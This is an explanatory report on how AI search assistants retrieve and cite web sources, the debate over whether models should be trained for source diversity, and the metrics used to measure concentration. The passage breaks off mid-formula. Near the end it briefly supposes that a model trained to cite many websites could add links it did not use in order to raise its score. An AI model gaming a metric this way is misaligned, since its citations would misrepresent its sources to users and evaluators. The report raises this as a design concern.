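# Source concentration in AI assistants' answers, and whether models should be trained for pluralism

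## How an AI assistant finds and cites its sources

In AI search, a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, looks up web pages and writes an answer with links to some of them. The user gets a few paragraphs of prose instead of the list that an older search engine gives. Chat assistants with web access, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, work this way. So do AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its ordinary results, and AI Mode, a conversational version of Google's search engine. The software picks the pages and many users read only the answer, which raises the question of whether the software picks from too few websites.

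### How many people use AI search

OpenAI put ChatGPT at more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). AI Overviews probably reach more people than either, since they appear without anyone asking for them. *The AI Search Report* (2026), by the marketing agency SimpleTiger, cites a secondhand figure of more than 2.5 billion users for them.

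Much of what people do with a chatbot involves no search. Adam Fry of OpenAI said in an interview that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" now equal roughly a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web, though traffic data differ (Southern, 2026, *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that the company has not explained how it compared the two volumes, so the fifth is best taken as a rough company claim. The traffic analysts at Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT users still use Google (cited in Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*).

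Far fewer people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 percent of survey respondents worldwide used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and only 1 percent called AI their main source of news. Use was 17 percent in the youngest age group and 5 percent in the oldest. When asked for their reasons, 35 percent said they use chatbots to compile stories from different outlets, which means they rely on the assistant for the range of what they read.

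### From a question to a citation

Suppose a resident asks an AI assistant, "Should my city ban cars from its centre?" AI companies don't disclose everything that happens next, but their documentation covers enough to trace how the assistant produces an answer. *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) provides figures from 4,706 queries put to Google's ordinary search and to five AI systems. Newer models have since replaced those tested in September 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how widely such systems can differ than of how today's products behave.

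The model first decides whether to search. OpenAI tells developers that its models can search or not, depending on the prompt. The car question is an old one, so a model could answer it from its training without consulting any websites. In tests by Kirsten and colleagues, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with search as an optional tool consulted less than one page per query on average. A version that always searched retrieved 4, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini each retrieved 9, and Perplexity's Sonar retrieved 14. Answers are often accurate without a search. When the researchers asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, the optional-search version never searched and got every one right. It did worse on news, and answered a query about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death by stating that he was alive. Google similarly shows an AI Overview only when its systems judge that the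 overview adds something to the ordinary results, and it disables the feature for certain breaking-news queries, according to the Reuters Institute.

If the model does search, it rewrites the question. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then search for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The rewriting can also draw on the user's approximate location and saved memories, so a vegan who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes three searches, for the best weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds.

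For the car question, the queries might be "car-free centre effect on shops", "pedestrian zone air quality study" and the name of the city followed by "traffic plan". A page on how disabled residents get to the doctor in a car-free district matches none of these, so it never comes up, however good it is. Fan-out can also widen the range of sources. Google says it allows "a wider and more diverse set of helpful links" than a classic web search. The effect depends on whether the queries cover several sides of the question or only one.

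The queries then go to an index, a store of pages that an automated crawler has collected. Google uses the same index for AI answers as for ordinary search, and a page can appear in an AI answer only if it is in that index, is eligible to appear with a snippet, and belongs to a site included in the AI features. AWS's *Web Search*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud service, describes an index that Amazon built itself. OpenAI relies partly on outside search providers. OpenAI says the edition of ChatGPT for organisations may send its queries to Microsoft's Bing, which Microsoft also uses for the web search it offers with OpenAI models on its own cloud. Two assistants under different brands can therefore depend on the same index, and a page missing from it is missing from both. Publishers can also keep their pages out, since OpenAI asks any site that wants to appear to let its crawler in,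 and some sites block crawlers or refuse access without a licence.

An index returns more pages than the model will read, so their order strongly affects which ones it reads. Google relies on its core search ranking for this. OpenAI mentions "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information, but doesn't list them. A system may then rerank the pages before the model reads them. A source can drop out at this stage even if no rule excludes it. If ten near-identical pages about shop takings all match the query closely, and the system scores each page on its own, they can fill the first ten places and leave the best opposing case in eleventh. The selected pages may also differ from those on the ordinary results page. Kirsten and colleagues found that on average 53 percent of the domains used as sources for an AI Overview were absent from Google's top ten for the same query,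 and 27 percent were absent from the top hundred. Fan-out is a likely reason, since the extra queries return their own results.

The model may have very little to read at first. AWS describes each search result as a title, a web address and a snippet of text, and the model can reword its query and search again if these are not enough. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can also open a page and look for a passage inside it. But a default cap limits how much text a search returns, and lifting it makes searches slower and more expensive. This puts a long report with its main finding on page forty at a disadvantage against a short article with the finding at the top.

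Developers who build products on the tool can narrow its sources much further by listing up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains. One of OpenAI's code samples limits the search for a question about a diabetes drug to five medical and government sites, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia by name. That choice is defensible for a medical product, but the product's users may never learn of it.

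The model then writes its answer and attaches citations. According to OpenAI, the links in the text show only the most relevant references, and the full list of pages consulted is often longer. So a page can inform the answer about car bans without being linked in the text, and a count of those links can miss some of the model's sources.

### Ten links and one answer

Ordinary search stops after the ranking. The resident sees about ten links, perhaps to the city council, a motorists' club, a cycling campaign and some newspapers, and decides which to open. Sources drop out here too. Earlier research that Kirsten and colleagues cite found that users rarely look past the first ten results, and often not past the third. Ordinary search and AI assistants therefore both leave the user with few sources. In ordinary search, though, the links that the user skips stay on the screen, and their names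 alone give some idea of who has a stake in the matter.

AI search sometimes gives more links than ordinary search. Ordinary search returned ten results for nearly every query, while AI Overviews had a median of 9 links. The tenth of AI Overviews queries with the most links got 17 or more, and the tenth with the fewest got one or none.

AI search and ordinary search differ more in how they handle disagreement. Kirsten and colleagues used questions whose answer could only be yes, no or mixed. The AI systems answered yes 55 percent of the time, no 19 percent and mixed 26 percent. On the ordinary results page, all ten results agreed for only 16 percent of the questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI search, because ten separate snippets will seldom agree completely, and many of the questions were factual, so a plain yes may be correct. Still, about three quarters of the AI answers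 were a plain yes or no, and a reader who sees only that has no sign that the sources might disagree.

The systems changed their verdict in 9 to 27 percent of cases when asked the same question again five minutes later, even with randomness set to zero on the systems that had that setting. Google's AI Overview first answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then that it does. Two neighbours who ask about the car ban on the same afternoon could get opposite advice.

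A careful user can check an answer by clicking through to its sources. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source from a news chatbot, against 19 percent from search. Most of that gap exists because few people use chatbots for news, about 9 percent in the 27 markets where the institute asked. Roughly four in ten of those users say they always or often click through, though people tend to overstate good habits in surveys. Chatbot users were also more likely than search users to say they click to verify the news.

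### Sources, viewpoints and wording

The complaint that assistants use too few sources can mean several things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

Source concentration can refer to how many different websites a single answer cites or to how citations are spread across all answers. An assistant that always cites the same nine sites gives each user more sources than one that cites three new sites for every question, but it sends far less attention to the rest of the web. Telling the two apart requires counting citations over many answers and measuring how evenly they are distributed. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the two sets of links overlapped by only 18 percent for AI Overviews, against 45 percent for ordinary search. AI Overviews evidently do not return to a fixed list of pages, but they could still return to the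 same few websites, since the comparison was between pages.

Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions an answer presents, regardless of how many sites it draws on. Wording is the least important of the four and the easiest to notice, and it can vary while the content stays the same. In the same study, repeated answers to one question had vocabulary overlap scores between 0.27 and 0.63, where 1 means an identical vocabulary. Yet over two months, the topics covered stayed largely the same while the links changed.

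On the car question, the number of sources an answer cites can differ widely from the number of viewpoints or pieces of evidence it presents. A news agency, which sells its reports to other media, might report that shop takings rose in a town that closed its centre to cars. If ten newspapers put the story on their websites under ten headlines, an answer that cites all of them still presents only one viewpoint and one piece of evidence. But an answer could present three viewpoints by citing a single page on which the city council sums up a public consultation. Some residents might want all private cars out, others might want to charge drivers and exempt disabled people, and a third group might prefer to leave the streets open and spend the money on buses.

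The first answer would score ten times as high as the second if diversity were measured by counting websites, but the second is more useful to someone deciding how to vote. Its weakness is that the council alone describes all three positions, and may have stated the other two badly if it favours the ban. A reader could check the council's account against independent sources, but ten copies of an agency report don't provide that check.

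More sources also do not guarantee more content. Kirsten and colleagues listed the main concepts that came up for each query and found that the AI systems covered between 71 and 78 percent of them. The ordinary search results covered 78 percent, usually mostly through the first five links. GPT-4o with optional search cited almost nothing, yet its coverage was the lowest by only a few points. However, an answer can cover many concepts without covering many viewpoints. For example, it can mention air quality, shops and parking while arguing for one side throughout.

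The first question is whether assistants' sourcing is narrow, and in which of these senses. The second is whether developers should train models to widen it if it is. Audits can answer the first, at least for the systems and questions tested. The second also depends on what people want an assistant for and how far training can reduce the narrowing. Developers can train a model to search more often, to send queries on several sides of a question, and to open and cite different pages, but training can't add a page to a search index if the page's owner has kept it out.

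## Three views on whether assistants should aim for source diversity

People who have written about narrow sourcing disagree about what to do about it. Some want developers to make source diversity a goal of the assistant. Others want the assistant to pick the most accurate and relevant pages, even if they come from only a few websites. A third group would leave the model alone and change what surrounds it, such as the licensing deals that affect which publishers it can read. These views overlap, and several of the writers below discuss only news, where diversity is easier to justify than in, say, answers about tax deadlines.

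### Diversity as a goal of the assistant

Three MIT researchers, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), make the most direct demand for source diversity in *The Rise of AI Search*. They ask platforms to adopt "diversity quotas for reliable sources" and to set diversity objectives for each topic, so that assistants stop relying on a few "usual suspects". Their examples are Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, which other audits found among the most cited sources in Google's AI Overviews.

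Much of Aral and colleagues' argument is economic. Language models summarise what other people have found out, and many websites fund that work with money they earn from visitors. If the assistant's answer is enough for most people, fewer of them click through to the sources, and if the remaining links go mostly to the biggest sites, small publishers lose the most. Some would stop producing, leaving assistants with less to draw on. A quota would send some visitors back to smaller sites. Aral and colleagues also think there is little time to act, because once billions of people are used to getting answers directly from assistants, publishers and platforms will organise themselves around that habit.

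The word "reliable" in their proposal means that an assistant wouldn't have to cite untrustworthy sources to meet its quota. But they don't specify the size of the quota or how to judge reliability. They also don't say who would set the objective for each topic, though an answer about a vaccine's side effects presumably needs a different range of sources from one about banning cars from a city centre.

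The quota is one of five things they ask of platforms. They also want every substantial claim in an answer to link to the exact passage that supports it. Badges on contested claims and some marking of the system's confidence would keep disagreements between reputable sources visible, and the badges would widen the range of viewpoints. Platforms would also publish quarterly figures, by country and topic, on how often AI answers appear, how many sources the answers cite and how often people click through. Finally, they want platforms to pay publishers through licences and revenue sharing, and to honour a "no summary" signal that would let a publisher refuse word-for-word extraction of its text and still appear in search. For regulators they suggest a "link-out floor", a minimum number of diverse links that answers about public health, civic matters or emergencies would have to show prominently.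 Like the quota, this would widen the range of sources.

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, bases the argument on democracy instead. An assistant that chooses which outlets to cite does part of the job editors used to do, and if it cites few of them, its users encounter fewer ideas. Yang doubts that users will correct this. People who compared two AI answers in Yang's data showed no significant preference for either the political leaning or the quality of the news sources cited. A company that tunes its product to user ratings would then get no signal that its sourcing is too narrow. Yang tentatively concludes that the remedy may lie in training, retrieval and ranking that explicitly account for political diversity and source credibility. Yang's target differs from the quota that Aral and colleagues want, because citing one left-leaning and one right-leaning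 newspaper might be enough to meet Yang's.

Neither proposal specifies what kind of diversity is wanted, or how much. The fullest attempt at an answer predates AI search. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), Natali Helberger, who works on information law at the University of Amsterdam, examines the software that picks articles for each reader of a news site or app. She starts from two jobs that the media do in a democracy, informing citizens and providing a forum where different opinions meet. Theories of democracy differ in how much weight they give each job, and they lead to different kinds of diversity.

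In liberal theories, citizens need to know enough to vote and may otherwise read whatever they like. Diversity then means a choice of topics, formats and sources that follows the reader's own interests. Nobody may deliberately exclude an opinion, but no opinion has a right to an audience, so a recommender may give popular ones more room. Helberger finds a use even for the filter bubble, in which software shows people only what they already like, because an expert who reads about one subject all day becomes a better expert. Liberals worry about concentrated power, including control over recommenders and the data that feed them.

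Participatory theories set a higher standard for citizens, who are supposed to take part in governing and so need to know about all the significant interests in their society, even those they wouldn't have looked for. A participatory recommender shows the main political views in proportion to their support, and may also nudge someone who mostly reads celebrity news towards some politics. In deliberative theories, people form their opinions by meeting arguments against them, so a recommender gives views equal room whatever their support. The most diverse recommendation for a given reader is the one that challenges what that reader believes, which means the system needs personal data about the reader's opinions. Helberger only sketches the critical theories, in which a recommender gives prominence to marginalised voices, in a provocative tone if necessary. Helberger doubts that a normal market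 would ever produce such a recommender.

If someone asks whether the city should ban cars, a liberal assistant would answer in as much depth as the person wants and give the other side on request. A participatory assistant would report where the main parties and interest groups stand. A deliberative assistant would present the opposing cases side by side. A critical assistant might begin with the disabled residents or night-shift workers whom the newspapers did not interview.

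Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, a team that included Helberger, turned these models into numbers. They propose five metrics, and the one they call Representation comes closest to viewpoint diversity:

Representation = Σ p(o) · log( p(o) / q(o) )

The sum runs over the opinions o on a subject, where q(o) is each opinion's share of what a user has seen and p(o) is the share it ought to have. The formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and a score of zero means a perfect match. The value of p depends on the theory of democracy chosen. For a participatory recommender, p is each opinion's share of all the available articles, a proxy for its weight in society. For a deliberative one, all opinions get the same share. For a critical one, the designers invert the participatory shares,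 so that the rarest opinion gets the most room.

Suppose 60 percent of the available articles on the car ban argue for banning all private cars, 30 percent for charging drivers, and 10 percent for leaving the streets open. The scores below for two possible answers use natural logarithms and the reciprocals of these shares.

| Theory | Target shares (%) | Answer that gives each view a third | Answer that splits 60/30/10 |
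|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory | 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Deliberative | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Critical | 11 / 22 / 67 | 0.25 | 1.01 |

No answer can score zero in more than one row. A developer who trains a model on such a metric has therefore chosen a theory of democracy, perhaps without realizing it. Liberal theory has no row because the team judges a liberal recommender mainly by another metric, Calibration, or how closely the recommendations match what the user read before.

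Representation measures which opinions appear, regardless of who expresses them, so the single council page that summarises three positions could score very well. A separate metric, Alternative Voices, compares how often members of minority groups appear in the recommendations with how often they appear in the available articles. Both metrics depend on software that can recognise opinions and the people who hold them, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues say that placing opinions relative to one another is extremely complex, even for humans. Their formula also treats opinions as unrelated, so charging drivers counts as no closer to a ban than doing nothing does.

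A single answer from an AI assistant would have to meet a stricter standard of diversity than a single news recommendation, at least on contested questions. Vrijenhoek and colleagues want the full range of views across all of a news app's recommendations together, not in each one, and someone who opens the app every morning can meet different views over a month. But a resident may ask an assistant about the car ban only once, the evening before a vote, and if the answer leaves out a position, there may be no second chance to include it.

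The framework has critics among people who share its aims. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders draws too heavily on liberal and deliberative theories and neglects agonism, the view that political conflict is permanent and should be kept in the open. Helberger also admits that the line between educating readers and manipulating them is thin once software starts to nudge them. Users could feel scolded by a chatbot that always presents the opposing case unasked.

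### Accuracy and relevance alone

Vrijenhoek and colleagues write that diversity "is not a goal in itself", meaning that it serves democracy. The second camp also sees diversity as a means, but to a correct and useful answer. In its view, there is no reason to retrieve a sixth source that neither changes the answer nor makes it more certain.

*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) describes the distinction in terms of credit. An evaluation gives diversity "intrinsic credit" when it rewards diversity directly, so a system that diversifies scores higher by design. It gives "instrumental credit" when it rewards only what reaches the final answer. The team, from the Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, studies only the instrumental case and takes no position on democracy, so its members are not opponents of Helberger. Still, their conclusion that developers should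 diversify selectively is about as clear a statement of this camp's view as there is.

They reason that a diversifying reranker skips close matches that resemble a passage it has already picked. This helps when the skipped passage is a near-copy. When it isn't, the replacement may be a passage on the right subject that lacks the answer, and Brouillette and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such passages did the most harm.

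One of their examples is a question that needed two encyclopedia articles, one on the 1925 Birthday Honours, a British list of awards, and one on King George V. Plain retrieval returned the honours lists for 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, but not the article on George V. A common diversifying method kept the 1925 list and added articles on Edward VII, George Champagne, Julius Meinl V and a Marquess of Bath, so its results were more varied but still missed George V. A gentler method that the team designed found both articles.

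They derive a rule from cases like this. The system estimates how many truly distinct documents are among its closest matches, and diversifies only if there are fewer than the number of pieces of evidence the question needs. It therefore never diversifies for a question that needs only one fact.

Such a rule would still produce some variety in answers to the resident's questions. The council's page is enough for the parking office's opening hours. The question about the car ban needs evidence on shop takings, air quality and access for disabled people, and arguably the best case on each side, so a system designed only to give a good answer would have to use several sources. This camp and the first would often pick the same pages, but they would differ over a local newspaper that reports the same facts as a national one, slightly less well. Someone who ranks by accuracy and relevance has no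 reason to cite the local paper, but Aral and colleagues do, because they want to keep it in business.

Another view is that a few sources may dominate because they are the best. If a million people ask about the safe dose of a common painkiller, the same medical page may be the right one for all of them. Citations across those answers would be extremely concentrated, but no user would be worse off. This applies to some extent to news as well, since an assistant loses no evidence by citing a news agency instead of ten papers that republish its story. Yang found that OpenAI's models had both the most concentrated news citations of the three providers studied and the highest share of high-quality outlets. A comparison of three providers shows only that concentration and quality can go together, but that is a reason not to assume that concentrated sourcing is bad.

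Aiming for source diversity can also produce false balance, the journalists' term for giving two sides equal room when the evidence heavily favours one. If someone asks whether exhaust fumes damage the lungs, an answer that gives half its length to people who deny it misinforms the reader, however many websites it cites. The equal shares of the deliberative model would be an especially bad target for such questions. Helberger's models concern opinions and don't require equal treatment of true and false claims, but real questions mix opinion and fact. Whether a car ban is wise depends partly on whether shops lose customers, a factual question on which one side may be wrong. A model trained to balance opinions would have to separate these parts reliably. Limiting a quota to reliable sources would not fully solve the problem, since a reliable newspaper can print a mistaken opinion piece.

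This camp's position is weakest on questions with no correct answer. Even once the evidence on shops and air is in, people still have to decide whether a quieter centre is worth a longer trip to the doctor. The answers can't be ranked by accuracy, and ranking them by relevance to the query will favour whichever position matches the wording of the question or the searches the model happened to run. The camp can draw a defence from liberal theory, since no view has a right to an audience and the user can always ask again. A developer without a diversity target also avoids ruling on which political positions deserve space. Yang would reply that the ranking decides this anyway, without anyone having thought about it.

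### Changing what surrounds the model

The third camp attributes source concentration largely to causes outside the model. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, argues in *AI's got news for you* that AI companies make "invisible editorial choices" about what the public gets to read. Its main example is the BBC. According to *Revealed* (2026), IPPR's press statement on the report, the BBC was absent from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries, although it is Britain's most used and most trusted news outlet. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, came first on ChatGPT. The BBC has tried to block AI companies from its content, and IPPR notes that ChatGPT appears to respect this and that the public loses out as a result. If such terms of access are the cause, training a model to use more varied sources won't return the BBC to its answers.

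IPPR therefore wants AI companies to pay for the news they use, through collective licences that cover a wide range of publishers. Collective licences would address a problem that the report itself raises, in a passage quoted by Tobitt (2026) in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*. If assistants favour the publications they have licensed, deals struck one at a time could shut out small and local outlets, which are less likely to be offered any. An independent taskforce would help the industry agree on a common licence. According to the Public Interest News Foundation's *Could AI be a ‘force for good’ in local news?*, an independent expert would chair the taskforce, and broadcasting, print and local news would all have seats. IPPR also wants Britain's competition regulator to use its powers over Google to get the company to negotiate.

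The other proposals concern readers. Standardised "nutrition labels" would show where an AI news answer comes from and how the system selected its sources, and users would have more say over the answers they receive. The BBC would use public money to lead a public interest AI news service. Carsten Jung, who wrote the report with Roa Powell, doesn't expect any of this to "happen by itself" and wants the government to act.

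Others propose similar remedies. The European think tank interface includes "democratic funding for journalism" among the measures in its policy brief on AI Overviews. Helberger is now close to this camp too. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, recommends publicly funded digital infrastructure that news organisations can share, collective bargaining, especially for local outlets, and support for start-ups that serve the public interest. It describes the effects of generative AI on media pluralism as still theoretical, though plausible in the long term. These recommendations don't contradict Helberger's 2019 work, which was about recommenders that news organisations could run according to their own editorial missions. But a handful of technology companies run the leading AI models, so a publisher that wants a more deliberative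 chatbot can't simply build that into ChatGPT.

Competition and user settings also fit this view, and the liberal model provides the argument for them. Helberger imagined "a diversity of recommenders for a diversity of user needs", with readers choosing how the software selects. An assistant might offer a setting that puts local newspapers first, or one that always adds the strongest opposing case. IPPR found that each tool it tested favoured different news brands. If that holds generally, people could reach a fairly wide range of outlets across assistants even though each assistant is narrow, and no company or ministry would have to define the right mix.

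The drawback is that this leaves a lot to users. Someone who uses only ChatGPT gains nothing when Perplexity cites different newspapers. Many people never open a settings menu, which Helberger thinks is fine so long as it is their own choice. Competing assistants also add less variety when they share a search index. Licensing lets an assistant read a small publisher's pages, but the retrieval system can still rank them fortieth. This may be why Aral and colleagues ask for both licences and quotas.

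### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts, starting with whether assistants' sourcing is concentrated and what it is being compared with. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) compared IPPR's figures with British data from 2017 on news that people reached directly or through search engines, aggregators and social media, and found the AI tools far more concentrated than any of these. Nielsen warns that the data are not directly comparable, because most of the 2017 figures come from tracking real people and the AI figures come from test queries. A comparison with ordinary search results for the same queries might give a different result. If assistants' sourcing is no narrower than that of the services they replace, the case for a quota is weaker, except for those who thought those services were too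 narrow as well.

The right remedy depends on why a few sources dominate. IPPR's measures address blocked crawlers and exclusive deals, but they would do little about a ranking system that favors famous websites. If a few sites dominate because they are better, both IPPR's measures and changes to the ranking system could make answers worse.

The right remedy also depends on whom narrow sourcing harms. Aral and colleagues worry a good deal about publishers, while Yang and Helberger worry mainly about citizens, and a remedy for one group may not help the other. For example, an answer that draws three viewpoints from the council's page serves the resident but earns the local newspaper nothing. An answer with ten links does little for either if nobody clicks them.

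How far apart the first two camps are depends on whether using a wider range of sources makes answers less accurate. If it doesn't, people who favor ranking by accuracy have little to object to beyond the extra computing. If it does, supporters of quotas have to say how many wrong answers about medicines or election dates they would accept for a healthier information market, and on which topics.

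A diversity target also has to be hard to game. A website owner could spread the same articles over ten domains to fill a quota. A model trained to cite many websites could learn to add links it didn't use in its answer, which would raise its score but make its citations less informative.

Finally, somebody has to define the fair range. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard", and Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to each media company. *Diversity in News Recommendations (2020)* ties the type of diversity to an organisation's editorial mission and business model. That works for a newspaper, whose readers can buy a different one. An assistant with a billion users in countries with very different politics has no comparable mission, and a company that picks one for everybody gains the kind of power over opinion that liberal theorists warn against. IPPR's approach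 avoids only part of the problem, because someone still has to decide which publishers may join the collective licence and what goes on the label.

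## How source concentration is measured

An auditor has to reduce thousands of citations to a number to tell whether an assistant's sourcing is narrow. Auditors can use several measures from economics, ecology and search research, but these can rank the same assistants in opposite orders.

Three hypothetical engines each make 100 citations. Engine A cites five sites 20 times each. Engine B cites 100 sites once each. Engine C cites one site 50 times and 50 other sites once each.

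| Measure | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most cited site | 20% | 1% | 50% |
| Share of the five most cited sites | 100% | 5% | 54% |
| Gini index | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| HHI | 2,000 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Effective number of sources, from HHI | 5 | 100 | 3.9 |
| Shannon entropy | 1.61 | 4.61 | 2.65 |
| Effective number of sources, from entropy | 5 | 100 | 14.1 |

### Shares, inequality and effective numbers

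The simplest measure is the top-k share, the part of all citations that goes to the k most cited sources. If s₁ is the share of the most cited source, s₂ that of the next one, and so on, then:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_k

A top-k share is easy to understand, but it depends on the choice of k. Engine C is the most concentrated when k is one, but engine A is when k is five. The measure also ignores how citations are distributed within the top group and below it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of product recommendations, therefore also reports how many domains it takes to reach 50 and 80 percent of the total. For ChatGPT, it took 90 and 284 domains, respectively, out of 470.

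The Gini index measures inequality among the sources. Here xᵢ is the number of citations to source i, n is the number of sources with at least one citation, and x̄ is the average number of citations per source:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 · n² · x̄)

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of sources. Engines A and B have no such differences, so both score zero, although B uses twenty times as many sites. The index doesn't distinguish between them because it leaves out the sites that an engine never cites. An auditor could add those sites as zeros. If the same 100 sites were available to both engines, A's index would rise to 0.95 and B's would stay at zero. This works when the full list is known. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), for example, measures how evenly people's reading spreads over a set of news topics. But nobody has a list of all the websites that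 could help answer a question, and the result depends heavily on the length of the auditor's list.

The HHI, which economists use to judge whether a few companies dominate a market, squares each source's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = Σ (100 · sᵢ)²

The HHI divided by 10,000 is the chance that two citations picked at random go to the same site, which is 20 percent for A and 1 percent for B. Squaring the shares gives the biggest sources most of the weight. The fifty small sites in C receive half of all citations but contribute only 50 of its 2,550 points, so the HHI barely reflects the long tail. Some researchers rescale the index so that its minimum is zero for any number of sources. A and B then both score zero, as they do on the Gini index.

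Shannon entropy comes from information theory and measures how hard it is to guess which source the next citation will go to:

H = −Σ sᵢ · ln sᵢ

It gives small sources more weight than the HHI does, but few readers know what an entropy of 2.65 means. The effective number of sources solves that problem, and auditors can calculate it from either measure:

Effective number from HHI = 10,000 / HHI

Effective number from entropy = e^H

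When an engine uses all its sources equally, both versions equal the actual number of sources. For C, the HHI version gives 3.9, which is below A's value, and the entropy version gives 14.1, which is well above A's. The HHI version is more useful for checking whether one site dominates, and the entropy version for checking whether small sites get any share at all.

Neither version can exceed the number of citations collected. Engine B scores 100 because it made 100 citations. With 10,000 citations, it might have scored 100 or 5,000. Comparisons between engines should therefore use similar numbers of citations. None of these measures reflects who the sources are. If Engine A replaced its five sites with five that publish invented health advice, every figure in its column would stay the same.

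### Within one answer and across many

The formulas above pool the citations from all answers, so they don't show how many sources each user saw. Suppose engine A wrote 20 answers with five sources each, and engine B wrote 100 answers with one source each. B is far more diverse across answers but less diverse within each one.

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, use a measure that compares answers with one another. For each pair of answers i and j, with sets of news outlets Sᵢ and Sⱼ, they calculate

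|Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / ( |Sᵢ| · |Sⱼ| )

One measure of source concentration starts with the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked at random from another. Averaging this chance over all pairs of answers and taking the inverse gives the effective number of outlets. Assistant A lists the same five outlets in every answer, so the average is 5/25, or 0.2, and the effective number is five. No two of Assistant B's answers share an outlet, so the average is zero and the effective number has no upper limit, because 100 answers are too few to show how many outlets B draws on.

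The method also gives each answer the same weight, however many links it has, which matters for ChatGPT. In *Sources of Truth*, an audit of answers to questions about mental health, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's English answers had 32 citations on average, while the medians for all three products they tested were between 10 and 12. A few answers with very many citations raised ChatGPT's average, and in a pooled count those answers would disproportionately affect which sites appear to dominate.

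The two levels also give different results in real data. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied which websites American households visited from ChatGPT and from Google between October 2024 and July 2025. When all households were pooled, visits from Google were more concentrated, with an HHI about three and a half times that of visits from ChatGPT. Within a single household's week, visits from ChatGPT were no less concentrated than visits from Google, and they were more concentrated than visits from Google among households that made at least five visits from each. A likely explanation is that different households use ChatGPT to reach different specialist sites.

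### Coverage, distance and overlap

Search researchers have ways to measure whether pages differ in content, which a count of sites doesn't capture. One of these measures, subtopic recall, is the share of a question's subtopics that the retrieved pages cover. Suppose a good answer about the car ban has to cover shop takings, air quality and access for disabled people. Three pages about only shop takings score one third, even if they come from three different sites, while a single council page that covers all three subjects scores 1.

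Alpha-nDCG also takes account of repetition and order. Each page earns points for every subtopic it covers, but fewer if earlier pages have already covered it:

Gain of a page = Σ (1 − α)^(number of earlier pages on the same subtopic), summed over its subtopics

The measure then divides each page's gain by log₂(rank + 1), so that early pages count for more, adds up the results and divides the total by that of the best possible list. With α at 0.5, a first page on shop takings scores 1 point, a second 0.5 and a third 0.25. Three such pages total 1.44 after the discount for rank. The best possible list, with one page on each of the three subtopics, would total 2.13, so the repetitive list scores 1.44 / 2.13, or 0.68.

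Both measures depend on someone listing the subtopics. Brouillette and colleagues could take theirs from test questions that come with the documents needed to answer them. The car question doesn't come with such documents, so the auditor has to think of the subtopics. If the auditor doesn't think of night-shift workers, an answer that ignores them won't score any lower.

Recommender researchers often use intra-list distance, which needs no list of subtopics. Software converts each page into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, and the measure is the average distance between all pairs of pages:

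Intra-list distance = average of d(i, j) over all pairs of pages i and j

Irrelevant pages are far from relevant ones, so adding a soup recipe to the results for the car question would raise the distance score. Brouillette and colleagues therefore look at both kinds of measure. When distance rises while alpha-nDCG falls, they conclude that a method has spread the results out without improving coverage.

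Other measures from recommender research compare the mix of opinions shown with a target mix, as the Representation formula of Vrijenhoek and colleagues does. That formula divides by zero if an answer leaves out a position altogether. RADio, a later framework by Vrijenhoek and others, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the target p and the observed mix q with their average m:

JS = ½ Σ p · log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q · log₂(q / m)

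The result ranges from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. If the target gives each of three positions a third of the space, an answer that splits its space equally between two of them and omits the third scores 0.19. RADio can also give more weight to items near the top of a list.

Auditors compare engines with each other by measuring overlap, usually with Jaccard similarity, the number of sources that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

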